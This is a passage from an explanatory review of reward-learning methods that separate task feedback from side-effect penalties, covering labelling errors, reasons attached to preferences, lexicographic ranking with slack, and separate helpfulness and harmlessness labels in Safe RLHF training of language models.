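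Errors in pairs with an unsafe clip were much more harmful. DROPJ kept some of its advantage on the grass with up to 10 per cent of these answers wrong, but it broke down above about 15 per cent. The effect of errors on the average label helps to explain why. If each error reverses a label of 1 and the model is trained on many similar pairs, its best fit is the average label. With no errors, the best gap is unlimited. With 10 per cent errors, the average is 0.9 and the best gap is 2.2. With 25 per cent, the average is 0.75 and the gap is 1.1, the same as for a preference about speed.

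The researchers introduced these errors at random, but an impatient owner would make the same mistake repeatedly. Each time the owner calls a slow clip on bare floor unsafe and a fast one safe, the pair gets a label of 1. Random errors shrink the gap between safe and unsafe clips, but the owner's repeated errors would create an unlimited gap between fast and slow ones, giving a complaint about speed the weight meant for damage.

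A second person labelled the same clips to test whether the results depended on who did the labelling. Among pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2 per cent of those with an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the rest. The car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass, and its return was statistically indistinguishable from the first car's. This is reassuring about repeatability, but the agreement rates leave out many of the hardest cases because people could skip ambiguous clips. Both labellers also knew in advance that "unsafe" meant driving on the grass, so two owners asked about an unfamiliar kind of damage might agree less.

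Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried a way to catch mistakes in a person's answers. Several reward models, trained on answers already known to be correct, predict each new answer. If the models disagree with the person or with each other, the system asks the person to check the answer. In a preliminary test, this easily caught clear oversights. It might miss an owner's habit of calling slow work unsafe if the initial answers contain the same habit.

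### Several kinds of damage

In a harder version of the game, the track also has potholes and other cars. The person names the most serious problem in either clip (a collision, a pothole or grass), or leaves the reason as "default", and then picks the better clip. Each reason has its own weight, so people can compare two unsafe clips with different harms. The box's owner could label the two rugs separately and say that crossing the delicate one is worse. The adaptive querying described in the previous section obtained similar information by asking directly about severity.

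The extra detail took more work. Answers averaged 8.66 seconds with potholes and 9.07 seconds with potholes and cars. The researchers also increased the number of comparisons to 1,000 and 1,500 respectively, so the fullest version took nearly four hours to answer.

With potholes alone, the car drove on grass less, hit fewer potholes and earned a higher return with a default weight of 0.75 and safety weights of 1 than with every weight set to 1. The return improved partly because a car stuck in a pothole covers less track. Lowering the pothole weight even slightly, to 0.95, made the car hit potholes more often, though it almost never left the road. When the grass weight was 0.95 instead, the car avoided potholes even if that meant driving on grass.

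Once there were other cars, reducing the default weight no longer improved safety overall. The car had fewer collisions but hit more potholes and spent more time on grass. The researchers attribute this to people often rejecting clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't yet hit it. No accident was visible, so these answers counted as default reasons even though the people were worried about safety, and so reducing the default weight also reduced the influence of these early warnings. Asking for a reason didn't prevent the misattribution, because the categories described what happened in the clip rather than what concerned the person.

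One kind of damage can also cause another. When the researchers reduced the weight on collisions to 0.98, the car hit other cars more often, as expected, and those collisions pushed it into more potholes.

### Using a reason to choose the next question

In DROPJ, a reason only changes the label. JPAL-HA, an earlier method by the same researchers, also uses the reason to decide what to ask next. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) tested it in *How to Train Your Agent* on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which is fatal and ends the run. Before some moves, the agent proposes two actions. The person says which is better and adds a warning if at least one would be fatal. After a warning, the agent asks about other actions it could take from the same place, so it learns faster where the danger is.

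JPAL-HA builds on an algorithm that Frye and Feige introduced in *Parenting* (2019), in which the agent learns from human preferences and asks fewer questions in familiar situations. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 simulated training runs:

| Method | Deaths per run | Questions before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 0.07 | 26.3 |
| With reasons | 0.04 | 31.1 |
| With reasons and follow-up questions | 0.02 | 25.9 |

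Reasons alone reduced deaths, but the agent asked more questions before acting. Adding follow-up questions reduced deaths further and brought the number of initial questions back down. For the box-pushing robot, the useful follow-up would depend on the reason. If the owner objects because of the rug, the robot could ask whether it may go round the other side, but if the owner objects because the robot is slow, it would do better to ask about a shorter route.

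Eight people also used JPAL-HA to train a small wheeled robot on the same layout, taking about five minutes on average. The researchers' estimate of 5.9 seconds per answer comes from the fastest person in a computer-only version of the task. The average in that version was 3 minutes 45 seconds for 27 questions, or about 8.3 seconds per answer, which is close to the figure for DROPJ.

### Reasons in the trainer's own words

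A fixed list of reasons, like the narrow safety questions in the previous section, misses harms that its designer didn't anticipate. A tag such as "unsafe" also doesn't identify which feature of the scene was the problem. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the car drove much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to seek grey and avoid green.

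Some methods ask people which features matter. Hwang and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind and point out that it requires a structured set of features for each task. Their own method, ReCouPLe, accepts a sentence such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, the vector ψ, and a second network converts each clip into a vector φ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

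φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ,  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training makes the φ∥ reward account for the person's preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the φ⊥ reward to be the same for both clips.

Suppose two numbers describe each clip of the box-pushing robot, the first for keeping off the rug and the second for making progress. The owner prefers a clip of the robot moving fast on bare floor, (1, 1), to one of it moving slowly on the rug, (0, 0), "because it keeps off the rug". The reason vector is (1, 0), so the part of the preferred clip that matches the reason is (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). The model has to attribute the preference entirely to keeping off the rug. Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers don't correspond so neatly to single features.

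The strict version can go too far if the owner cares about both things but mentions only one. The looser version requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than everything else. Hwang and colleagues recommend it when people have many possible reasons and the clips differ in other ways that matter.

They tested ReCouPLe on simulated robot arms that were meant to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, each task always paired the larger cube with the same colour, and in testing they swapped the colours. A model trained on two tasks then had to judge which cube the arm should pick up. It ranked 60 per cent of pairs correctly without reasons and 82 per cent with the strict version of ReCouPLe. Accuracy was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so an owner might not have to explain every judgement. But a program supplied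 the reasons, which were always correct in this test. The researchers acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or costly to collect.

People can also explain what they want without comparing two clips. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that learns from comments such as "the robot should move faster". Learning from comments gave better performance in less time than learning from comparisons, and most users preferred it. In *Tell Me Why* (2024), Karalus proposes a method in which explanations can also cover individual steps. That could help in cases like the harmless strip of floor beside the rug in the previous section.

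A designer who collects reasons must still decide how to use them. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tag their preferences with reasons such as safety, smoothness or task efficiency. A model learns to predict both the preference and the tag, and the robot combines the resulting human reward with its task reward. If the task reward already penalizes slowness, preferences tagged "task efficiency" could make the robot count slowness twice. Hwang and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which the reason was an extra training target. Compared with the version without reasons, it raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points in the cube-lifting test, but by 27 points in a harder test with camera images and four tasks.

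*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets annotators name their own criteria in ordinary language and learns a separate reward for each. When a robot set a table, these rewards rose around the relevant parts of the task, while a reward learned from plain preferences jumped near the end, when the robot had completed no major step. The annotators also became more exacting and specific as the robot improved, so a list of reasons written at the start of training might not cover their later objections.

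## The case for ranking the task and the side effects

Even if an owner's labels cleanly separate complaints about slow work from complaints about damage, the robot still has to choose one route. Kazantzidis and colleagues' method recombined both kinds of complaint into a single reward, so enough extra speed could outweigh the penalty for crossing the rug. A designer can prevent such trades by keeping the task reward and the learned side-effect penalty separate until the robot chooses a route, then ranking one above the other.

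### Ranking with slack

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) describes a model for this, the lexicographic Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process, but several reward functions instead of one. The rewards are ranked, and each has a slack, δ.

The name "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, where the second letter affects the order only of words that share the first. Likewise, with no slack, the second objective only breaks ties on the first. Wray and colleagues consider this too rigid for some purposes because it rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving.

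Suppose the designer of the box-pushing robot ranks the task first. The fastest route, A, takes 10 steps, so the slack is the number of extra steps that the robot may spend on avoiding damage:

| Slack | Routes within the slack | Robot's choice | Steps | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | A, B | B | 14 | 5 |
| 6 | A, B, C | C | 16 | 0 |

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for finding how much slack the robot needs to do no damage. It first computes the best result on the task. It then removes every action that has a side effect, solves the task again, and returns the difference between the two results. In this example, the difference is 16 − 10 = 6. If the task can't be completed without those actions, the algorithm returns infinity. Some damage is then unavoidable, and the user has to choose the slack.

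The researchers prove that this is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, provided that the algorithm solves both problems exactly and knows which actions cause harm. But avoiding all side effects isn't always worth the extra steps. If route C took 40 steps, the algorithm would return a slack of 30, and the robot would take 26 more steps than on route B to remove the last 5 points of penalty. In that case, an owner might reasonably choose a slack of 4 instead.

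### An allowance for the trip or for each step

The table compares whole routes, but Wray and colleagues' planning algorithm applies the slack separately in each state. Let Q₁(s, a) be the most task reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s. The actions left for the second objective are

A₂(s) = {a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in that state. In other words, the robot keeps every action that is within η of the best one for the task. It then picks the action with the lowest expected penalty from those that remain.

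Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor, to guarantee that the total loss never exceeds δ. A robot that gave up η at every step forever would lose η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the robot loses a little at every step, but on a detour the robot usually loses the whole amount at one fork. With γ at 0.95, route A takes about 8.0 discounted steps and route C about 11.2, so turning towards C loses 3.2. Even if the designer sets the slack at 3.2, which is enough for the whole detour, the allowance at each step is only 0.16. The rule therefore removes the turn towards C, and the robot crosses the delicate rug.

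A designer can relax the allowance, as Wray and colleagues note, but then the guarantee no longer holds. A robot that may lose 3.2 at any fork could lose that much at several forks on the same trip. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) comment in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that allowances small enough to keep the guarantee are generally too small to express what users want.

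In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein apply the slack to the whole plan instead. Their algorithm finds the lowest expected task cost from the starting state, adds the slack to get a cap, and then minimises the second cost under that cap. This second stage is a constrained problem, but it always has a solution because the plan with the lowest expected task cost meets the cap. A fixed limit can be impossible to meet, for example if an owner demands delivery within 9 steps when the fastest route takes 10.

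In their search-and-rescue test, a vehicle must find a survivor quickly while saving fuel. Changing the slack allowed per step made time and fuel use jump, whereas changing the slack for the whole plan gave a finer balance. Planning over whole routes is harder to compute, but good search methods help. On one set of 30 random problems with about 88 million states each, a standard linear programming method solved none within an hour, while the search algorithms solved 26 to 28, depending on the version and the slack.

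### Why no weighted sum chooses route B

A weighted sum can't reproduce the middle row of the table. As the earlier arithmetic for a limit of 5 points showed, no weight on damage gives route B the lowest total. Whatever the weight, B's total is one step higher than the average of A's and C's, so at least one of them has a lower total.

That extra step is also a weakness in route B, because choosing between A and C by coin toss would avoid it without raising the expected penalty. With a slack of 4, the robot could take A on one trip in three and C on the other two. It would then average 14 steps, the same as on B, with an average penalty of 3.3 instead of 5. Miura and colleagues use a small example to show that, under a slack, policies that randomise can beat every policy that doesn't.

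Random policies are also easier to compute. Finding the best non-random policy under a slack is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, while linear programming finds the best random policy in polynomial time. Miura and colleagues add that a non-random policy can still be useful when people need to interpret it. Route B therefore supports ranking only if the owner wants the same route every day.

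Wray and colleagues prove that weighted sums can also fail for a reason unrelated to slack. In their example, the order of the two objectives varies between states. One pair of states needs weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and even these work only if the agent breaks ties in the right way. The other pair needs the same weights reversed, so no single set of weights works for all four states.

### How slack and weights did in the experiments

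In the box-pushing and driving tests, Saisubramanian and colleagues ran their agents with slacks from 40 to 100 per cent of the algorithm's estimate. The damage tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task changed very little. This was partly because of the layouts, in which the estimated slack was typically at most 15 per cent of the task's expected cost. In the three-route example, 15 per cent is a step and a half, which is not enough even for route B. An owner whose house resembles that example would face a harder choice than these tests posed.

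The researchers also compared their ranked agent with one that used a weighted sum. They adapted an earlier method that subtracts β times a measure of side effects from the task reward. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. Both agents could learn from exact penalties for randomly chosen actions, the most informative feedback in the study. With that feedback, the ranked agent reduced the damage substantially, while the weighted agent performed poorly however many answers it received.

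The weighted agent did much better, however, when it had a perfect model of the penalties. It sometimes came close to the oracle, an agent that knew the true penalties and avoided every side effect it could. The poor result therefore came from adding the two objectives together when the learned penalties contained errors, not from the addition alone.

An error of scale could cause this. With the true penalties and a weight of 0.8 per point, routes A and B both score 18 and route C scores 16, so the robot takes C, which has the lowest score. If the learned model halves every penalty, A scores 14 and the others score 16, so the robot takes A. A ranked robot with a slack of 6 still takes C, because halving the penalties doesn't change which route has the lowest penalty.

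The weighted sum handles other errors better. Suppose all three routes are harmless, but the model predicts a penalty of 0.1 on A and zero on C. The ranked robot uses any slack it has to reduce the penalty, so it takes six extra steps on every trip to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist. The weighted robot compares a total of 10.08 for A with 16 for C and takes A.

The comparison is also a limited test of the two designs. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their setting doesn't meet the earlier method's assumptions, so they had to adapt it. They also kept β below 1 to put the task first, but a higher weight on damage might have made up for penalties that the model underestimated.

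### Which objective should come first

Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first because their method is meant only for harms that aren't catastrophic and don't prevent the agent from finishing its job. If avoiding a rug made a robot take ten times as long, they suggest, its owner might prefer some dirt on the rug. Time and cleaning costs also come in different units, and ranking the task first means the owner doesn't have to convert between them. The owner only has to say how many extra steps are acceptable.

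Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, put safety first in systems where software controls physical equipment, such as cars and power grids, and an unsafe action can hurt someone or wreck a machine. In their example, a car should avoid collisions first, obey traffic rules second, and only then consider fuel or comfort.

The two orders often lead to the same behaviour. To see where they differ, suppose the robot may also stay where it is, which damages nothing, and suppose it doesn't randomise:

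| Situation | Task first, slack of 6 | Side effects first, no slack |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | C | C |
| Route C takes 160 steps | B | C, in 160 steps |
| Furniture blocks route C | B | Stays put |
| Furniture blocks B and C | A | Stays put |

In the top row, staying put and taking route C both have a penalty of zero. Task reward breaks the tie, so the robot makes its delivery. In the bottom two rows, every delivery does some damage, and no amount of delay can outweigh it, so the robot stays put. It would also stay put if route C had a one-in-a-thousand chance of scuffing something, because an expected penalty of 0.01 is more than zero. With a slack of 5 points on the penalty, the robot would deliver by route B in the third row.

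Although *LexiSafe* describes safety as the primary objective, its formal definition is less strict than the one in the right-hand column. The agent first looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost, where cost measures unsafe behaviour. It then maximises its reward over every policy whose expected cost is at or below a limit, κ. This limit is a constraint as defined in the first section. With κ at 5, the box-pushing robot would take route B even with route C open, because B is faster and meets the limit.

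The training method also contains a weighted sum. The agent learns offline, using only recorded data. Each round of training first makes low-cost actions more likely, then favors actions with a high value of reward minus a multiple of cost. The multiplier rises when the estimated cost is above the limit. Yang and colleagues include this cost term so that training for reward doesn't erase what the agent has just learned about safety.

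They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in which robots run, swim or drive in circles. The table shows the average results across all 12 tasks for their method and the two competitors that also stayed within the cost limit every time. The cost limit is 1.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward, but its cost was higher than LSPC-O's on 11 of the 12 tasks. Yang and colleagues regard any cost below the limit as safe, so by their standard LexiSafe made good use of the cost it was allowed. An owner who wanted as little damage as possible would prefer one of the other methods. A fourth method, CPQ, went to the opposite extreme on a task with a simulated ant, scoring zero for both cost and reward, while LexiSafe scored 0.51 for both. CPQ's ant achieved no more than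 one that stood still would have, though the scores don't show whether it did stand still.

Yang and colleagues also compared ranking with fixed weights in a driving simulator. They ranked crashes first, speeding second and reward last, and then swapped the first two. In both cases their agent brought the top-ranked cost under its limit before turning to the next. An agent with a weighted sum failed to drive satisfactorily at any of the crash weights they tried, from 10 to 5,000. However, its weights stayed fixed throughout training, whereas LexiSafe could adjust its multipliers, so the advantage may come from the adjustment as much as from the ranking.

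A designer can let the order depend on the state, as Wray and colleagues do for a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver is alert, the car puts speed first but can take up to 10 seconds longer than the fastest route to reach roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts those roads first. On street maps of ten cities, computing such a policy took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as computing one for a weighted sum on the same processor, a fairly modest increase.

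The penalty can also take more than one place in the ranking. If severe damage comes first, the task second and mild damage third, the box-pushing robot rules out the delicate rug and then prefers B to C because B is faster. A slack of two steps on the task lets it take C instead. This ranking needs feedback that separates severe from mild damage, which strict approval doesn't provide. The order could also come from data. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) proposes a method for inferring ranked rewards from people's observed preferences.

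### What a single reward cannot express

The arithmetic for route B covered only three routes and two columns of numbers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a much more general result. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks all its possible policies. They show that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank every policy in the same order only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

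A strict ranking is not a weighted sum, except in trivial cases, such as when one of two rewards never varies between policies or when they always agree. For a robot that puts damage first, compare two ways of making the delivery:

- Take route C but dawdle, so that the trip lasts 100 steps and damages nothing.
- Take route C at normal speed, but with a small chance of taking A instead.

The ranking places dawdling above the risky plan, however small the chance. A weighted sum that counts each point of penalty as 1,000 steps agrees when the chance is one in a hundred, because the risky plan then counts as about 116 steps. When the chance is one in a thousand, the risky plan counts as only about 26 steps, and the weighted sum places it above dawdling. With a higher weight on the penalty, the two methods agree at smaller chances, but they still disagree once the chance is small enough.

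Skalse and Abate show that constraints have the same problem. No single reward can reproduce a rule such as "keep the expected penalty below 5, then be as fast as possible", unless every policy meets the limit, no policy does, or the two rewards already rank policies the same way.

These results depend on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order, including bad ones. They note that a reward can always make one chosen policy the best if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. A designer could get route B by giving a reward of −1 for each step on B and −100 for each step elsewhere.

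They prefer the stricter requirement because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training is likely to find. The improvised reward for route B ranks the other routes badly. It penalizes route A by 1,000 and route C by 1,600, so a robot that failed to learn B would tend to take route A, across the delicate rug.

This is less of an obstacle to single-channel learning than it appears. An owner who approves of B and disapproves of A and C can teach a single reward that selects B, because the learned reward need not be a weighted sum of steps and penalties. A strict ranking that puts damage first is even easier to teach on these three routes, because any penalty above 0.6 steps per point makes C the best. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) likewise accept that a simpler, single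 reward may be enough for a particular task in a known and fixed environment.

### Whose preferences fit a ranking

Shakerinava and colleagues ask what conditions someone's preferences must meet for a ranking to be the right way to represent them. They start from expected utility theory, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, they can be represented by giving each gamble a single number. Under these axioms, a person can compare any two gambles (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them (independence). If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

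The axiom in question is continuity. An owner whose preferences satisfy it would accept a small enough chance of a ruined rug in return for a faster delivery. In 1954, Hausner showed that people who satisfy the other three axioms but not this one can still have consistent preferences. Representing those preferences takes a list of numbers for each option, and the lists are compared in order, the way words are alphabetized.

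Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. They prove that two numbers are then enough to rank policies. The first measures the probability of staying safe, and the second is the expected utility if nothing unsafe happens. The agent uses the second only to choose between equally safe policies.

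The extension to an agent that acts over time also assumes that past events don't change the agent's preferences about the future. There is then always a best policy that doesn't randomise, and it is best from every starting state. An agent with a constraint may need to randomise, and its best policy can depend on where it starts.

Slack removes these advantages because it turns the ranking back into a constraint. Suppose the owner allows at most 14 steps on average and wants as little damage as possible within that limit. The owner prefers route B to route C, which is too slow. An equal mixture of routes A and C averages 13 steps with a penalty of 5, while an equal mixture of A and B averages 12 steps with a penalty of 7.5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the owner prefers the one with C because its penalty is lower. Mixing in route A has reversed the preference, which violates independence.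 The axioms therefore support a strict ranking but not the ranking with slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues use.

A scuffed rug also fits Safety First poorly. That version of the theory treats all unsafe events as equally bad and ignores whatever happens after one, so a robot that had scuffed one rug would have no reason to spare the next. Shakerinava and colleagues' more general theorem allows longer lists of numbers, which could keep count of the damage. But they say ranking is appropriate only when people are unwilling to trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Most owners would probably risk a small stain to save an hour, so strict ranking is better suited to injuries than to minor damage like scuffed rugs.

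### Trouble with learning ranked objectives

The box-pushing agent has a model of its task, so it can calculate a plan. An agent without a model has to learn its ranked objectives by trial and error. Tercan and Prabhu found that a well-known family of methods for this can fail at very simple tasks.

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning methods learn a value for each action on each objective. They treat all values above a threshold on a higher objective as equally good, then compare actions on the next objective. A threshold is like asking to arrive within 30 minutes, whereas a slack is like asking to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time.

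Tercan and Prabhu tested the idea on a small maze. The agent's first objective was to reach a goal, the only place with a task reward, and its second was to avoid certain bad tiles. If the reward and the threshold are both 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, only the final move into the goal meets the threshold. The first move of a ten-step path to the goal, for example, is worth 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. Until the final move, the agent therefore considers only the goal and walks over the bad tiles.

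Removing the discount causes the opposite failure. Every move that leaves the goal within reach then has a value of 1, even a move away from the goal. The agent can formally satisfy its first objective by planning to reach the goal later, while it avoids bad tiles indefinitely. A box-pushing robot with this fault would circle on the bare floor and never deliver the box.

A reward of −1 per step would discourage the circling, but earlier researchers had identified that the methods ignore reward the agent has already received. A robot with four spare steps could use them and then behave as if it still had all four.

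Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and changes each adjustment so that it doesn't worsen higher-ranked objectives. In one maze, when avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, 4 of 10 did. This improves on methods that fail completely, but both tests used small mazes, and the second order, which Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend, was harder to learn.

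### A wrong penalty at the top of the ranking

Putting damage first also gives top priority to the part of the system that the robot had to learn from people. In the first section's example, the robot misread a single complaint about dawdling, which gave route C a false penalty of 10, as high as route A's and twice route B's. With that penalty, a robot that puts the task first, with a slack of 6, takes route B and loses four steps, while a robot that puts damage first and is allowed to stay put makes no deliveries.

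Someone who favors putting damage first could reply that the penalty should have some slack too, so that small errors don't matter. This works for the imaginary 0.1 in the earlier example. Here the robot wouldn't move until the slack reached 5, and it would then drag the box over the sturdier rug.

Another reply is that an owner will quickly notice an idle robot but may overlook a scuffed rug for weeks. The owner will soon complain about the idleness, but this helps only if the robot can record the complaint as being about the task. If it treats every disapproval as a report of damage, it could count the complaint as another penalty. It is safer for the robot to ask about the bare floor before it gives up on the delivery, as Bennett and colleagues' agent does when it is unsure whether an action is safe.

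Ranking does not protect against a missing penalty. If nobody has ever objected to either rug, all three routes have a learned penalty of zero, and the robot takes route A under either order.

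## Whether separate labels work better in training language models

Separating feedback on the task from feedback on side effects is useful only if people can judge the two separately and the agent learns more as a result. Most of the feedback in the robot experiments came from simulated trainers, which never confuse the two. Language models provide a larger test with human judgements. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this setting, helpfulness corresponds to task performance and harmlessness to avoiding side effects.

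### How far harmful answers resemble side effects

The comparison with the box-pushing robot works well for an answer that does its job but also causes some harm, such as a useful letter that needlessly includes a neighbour's address. A better letter would do the same job while leaving out the address, just as the robot can deliver the box over bare floor. A model that refuses every request is like a robot that never moves.

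The comparison fails when the harm is what the user asked for. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. Making the answer more complete makes it both more helpful and more harmful. This task has no equivalent of the bare-floor route, so the model can avoid the harm only by refusing.

Annotators also see the whole answer and work from a list of known harms, which a robot's owner doesn't have. Experiments with language models can therefore test whether it helps to separate two judgements that people already know how to make, but they are a weaker test of whether separate labels would reveal damage that nobody expected.

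### A reward model, a cost model and a moving weight

In Safe RLHF, annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model, which plays the part of the side-effect penalty, learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. If annotators found answer 1 more harmful than answer 2, training reduces

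−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

Here C is the cost the model assigns to an answer, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term raises the cost of the more harmful answer relative to that of the less harmful one. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes zero the boundary between them.

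The language model then learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within a limit. The multiplier λ, which sets the weight on cost, rises and falls during training, much as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ

J is the average cost minus the limit, and α is a step size. In the first round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. An average cost of 5 would raise λ to about 1.05, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.95.

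Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, adding prompts written to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the Elo formula, it would win about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons with the original model, respectively. These gains came from the whole method, and separate labels were only one part of it.

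### Whether annotators agree more

Dai and colleagues studied the labels themselves by having crowdworkers rejudge pairs of answers from the first round, this time giving one overall preference per pair.

| Judgement | Agreement between annotators | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 81% |
| Safety | 66.53% | 79% |
| One overall preference | 61.65% | 74% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes every judgement is a choice between two options, one of them right, and that each annotator independently picks the right one with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, even the separate labels are wrong about one time in five, twice the error rate used for the box-pushing robot's trainer.

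There may be no right answer about which response is better overall. Two annotators can agree that one response is both more helpful and more harmful than another, yet disagree about which is better overall, just as two owners might disagree about whether saving six steps is worth a scuffed rug. Some of the lower agreement on overall preference may therefore reflect different values rather than confusion. With separate labels, annotators don't have to make this tradeoff, because the designer decides how much harm to allow.

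Researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They agreed with the crowdworkers at least 90 per cent of the time on separate labels and less than 80 per cent of the time on single ones. The first figure is partly due to the team's rule of accepting a batch of labels only if agreement in the inspected sample reached 90 per cent.

The researchers also screened the annotators and gave them written guides, neither of which a robot's owner would have. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who stayed had matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' own answers on a test. The guides explained the difference between the separated criteria, because early discussions with the annotation team had suggested that crowdworkers might find it hard to grasp.

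A separate question does not guarantee a stable answer either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent from two datasets of human feedback. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Whether the labels caused the better results

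Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the single labels in the usual way. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The two methods differed in their labels, the number of models fitted to those labels, and whether training limited the predicted harmfulness of answers. Safe RLHF also had more information, because annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe as well as comparing the pairs.

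Another of their experiments kept the separate labels and both fitted models but replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed weight. They tried seven weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, so separate labels were not enough by themselves. The duality result from the box-pushing example shows that a suitable fixed weight can match the best value under a limit. But that result assumes perfectly optimised policies, and the seven weights may have missed the right one.

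A larger dataset from the same university allows a closer comparison. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected two kinds of preferences between pairs of answers: separate ones for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a single overall one. They trained three versions of Alpaca on these labels and on separate labels from BeaverTails, an older dataset. They then measured how often each trained model beat its own starting point. Each cell in the table gives the win rate for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

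| Starting model | Older data, separate labels | New data, single labels | New data, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8%; 83.7% | 81.4%; 86.1% | 87.3%; 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7%; 63.8% | 84.3%; 88.6% | 87.4%; 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9%; 77.1% | 82.5%; 86.8% | 87.8%; 92.5% |

In the new data, separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. But Ji and colleagues used the ordinary training method for the single labels and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so the gain could come from Safe RLHF's limit on cost rather than from the separate labels.

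The older data did worst in every row, despite its separate labels. The new dataset had clearer text, and people and AI systems labelled it together, which made the labels more consistent. In these experiments, data quality mattered more than whether the labels were separate.

### The same labels in one model or two

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of mixing the objectives. They used a dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Starting from each of six small language models, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They did this with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models in total. The models trained on both amount to single-channel learning, because their training doesn't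 include any label for which objective a comparison was about.

The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. Of the test cases that at least one specialised model judged correctly, the mixed model got 57 per cent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks. Even when it chose correctly, it separated the two answers by a smaller margin than the specialised models did.

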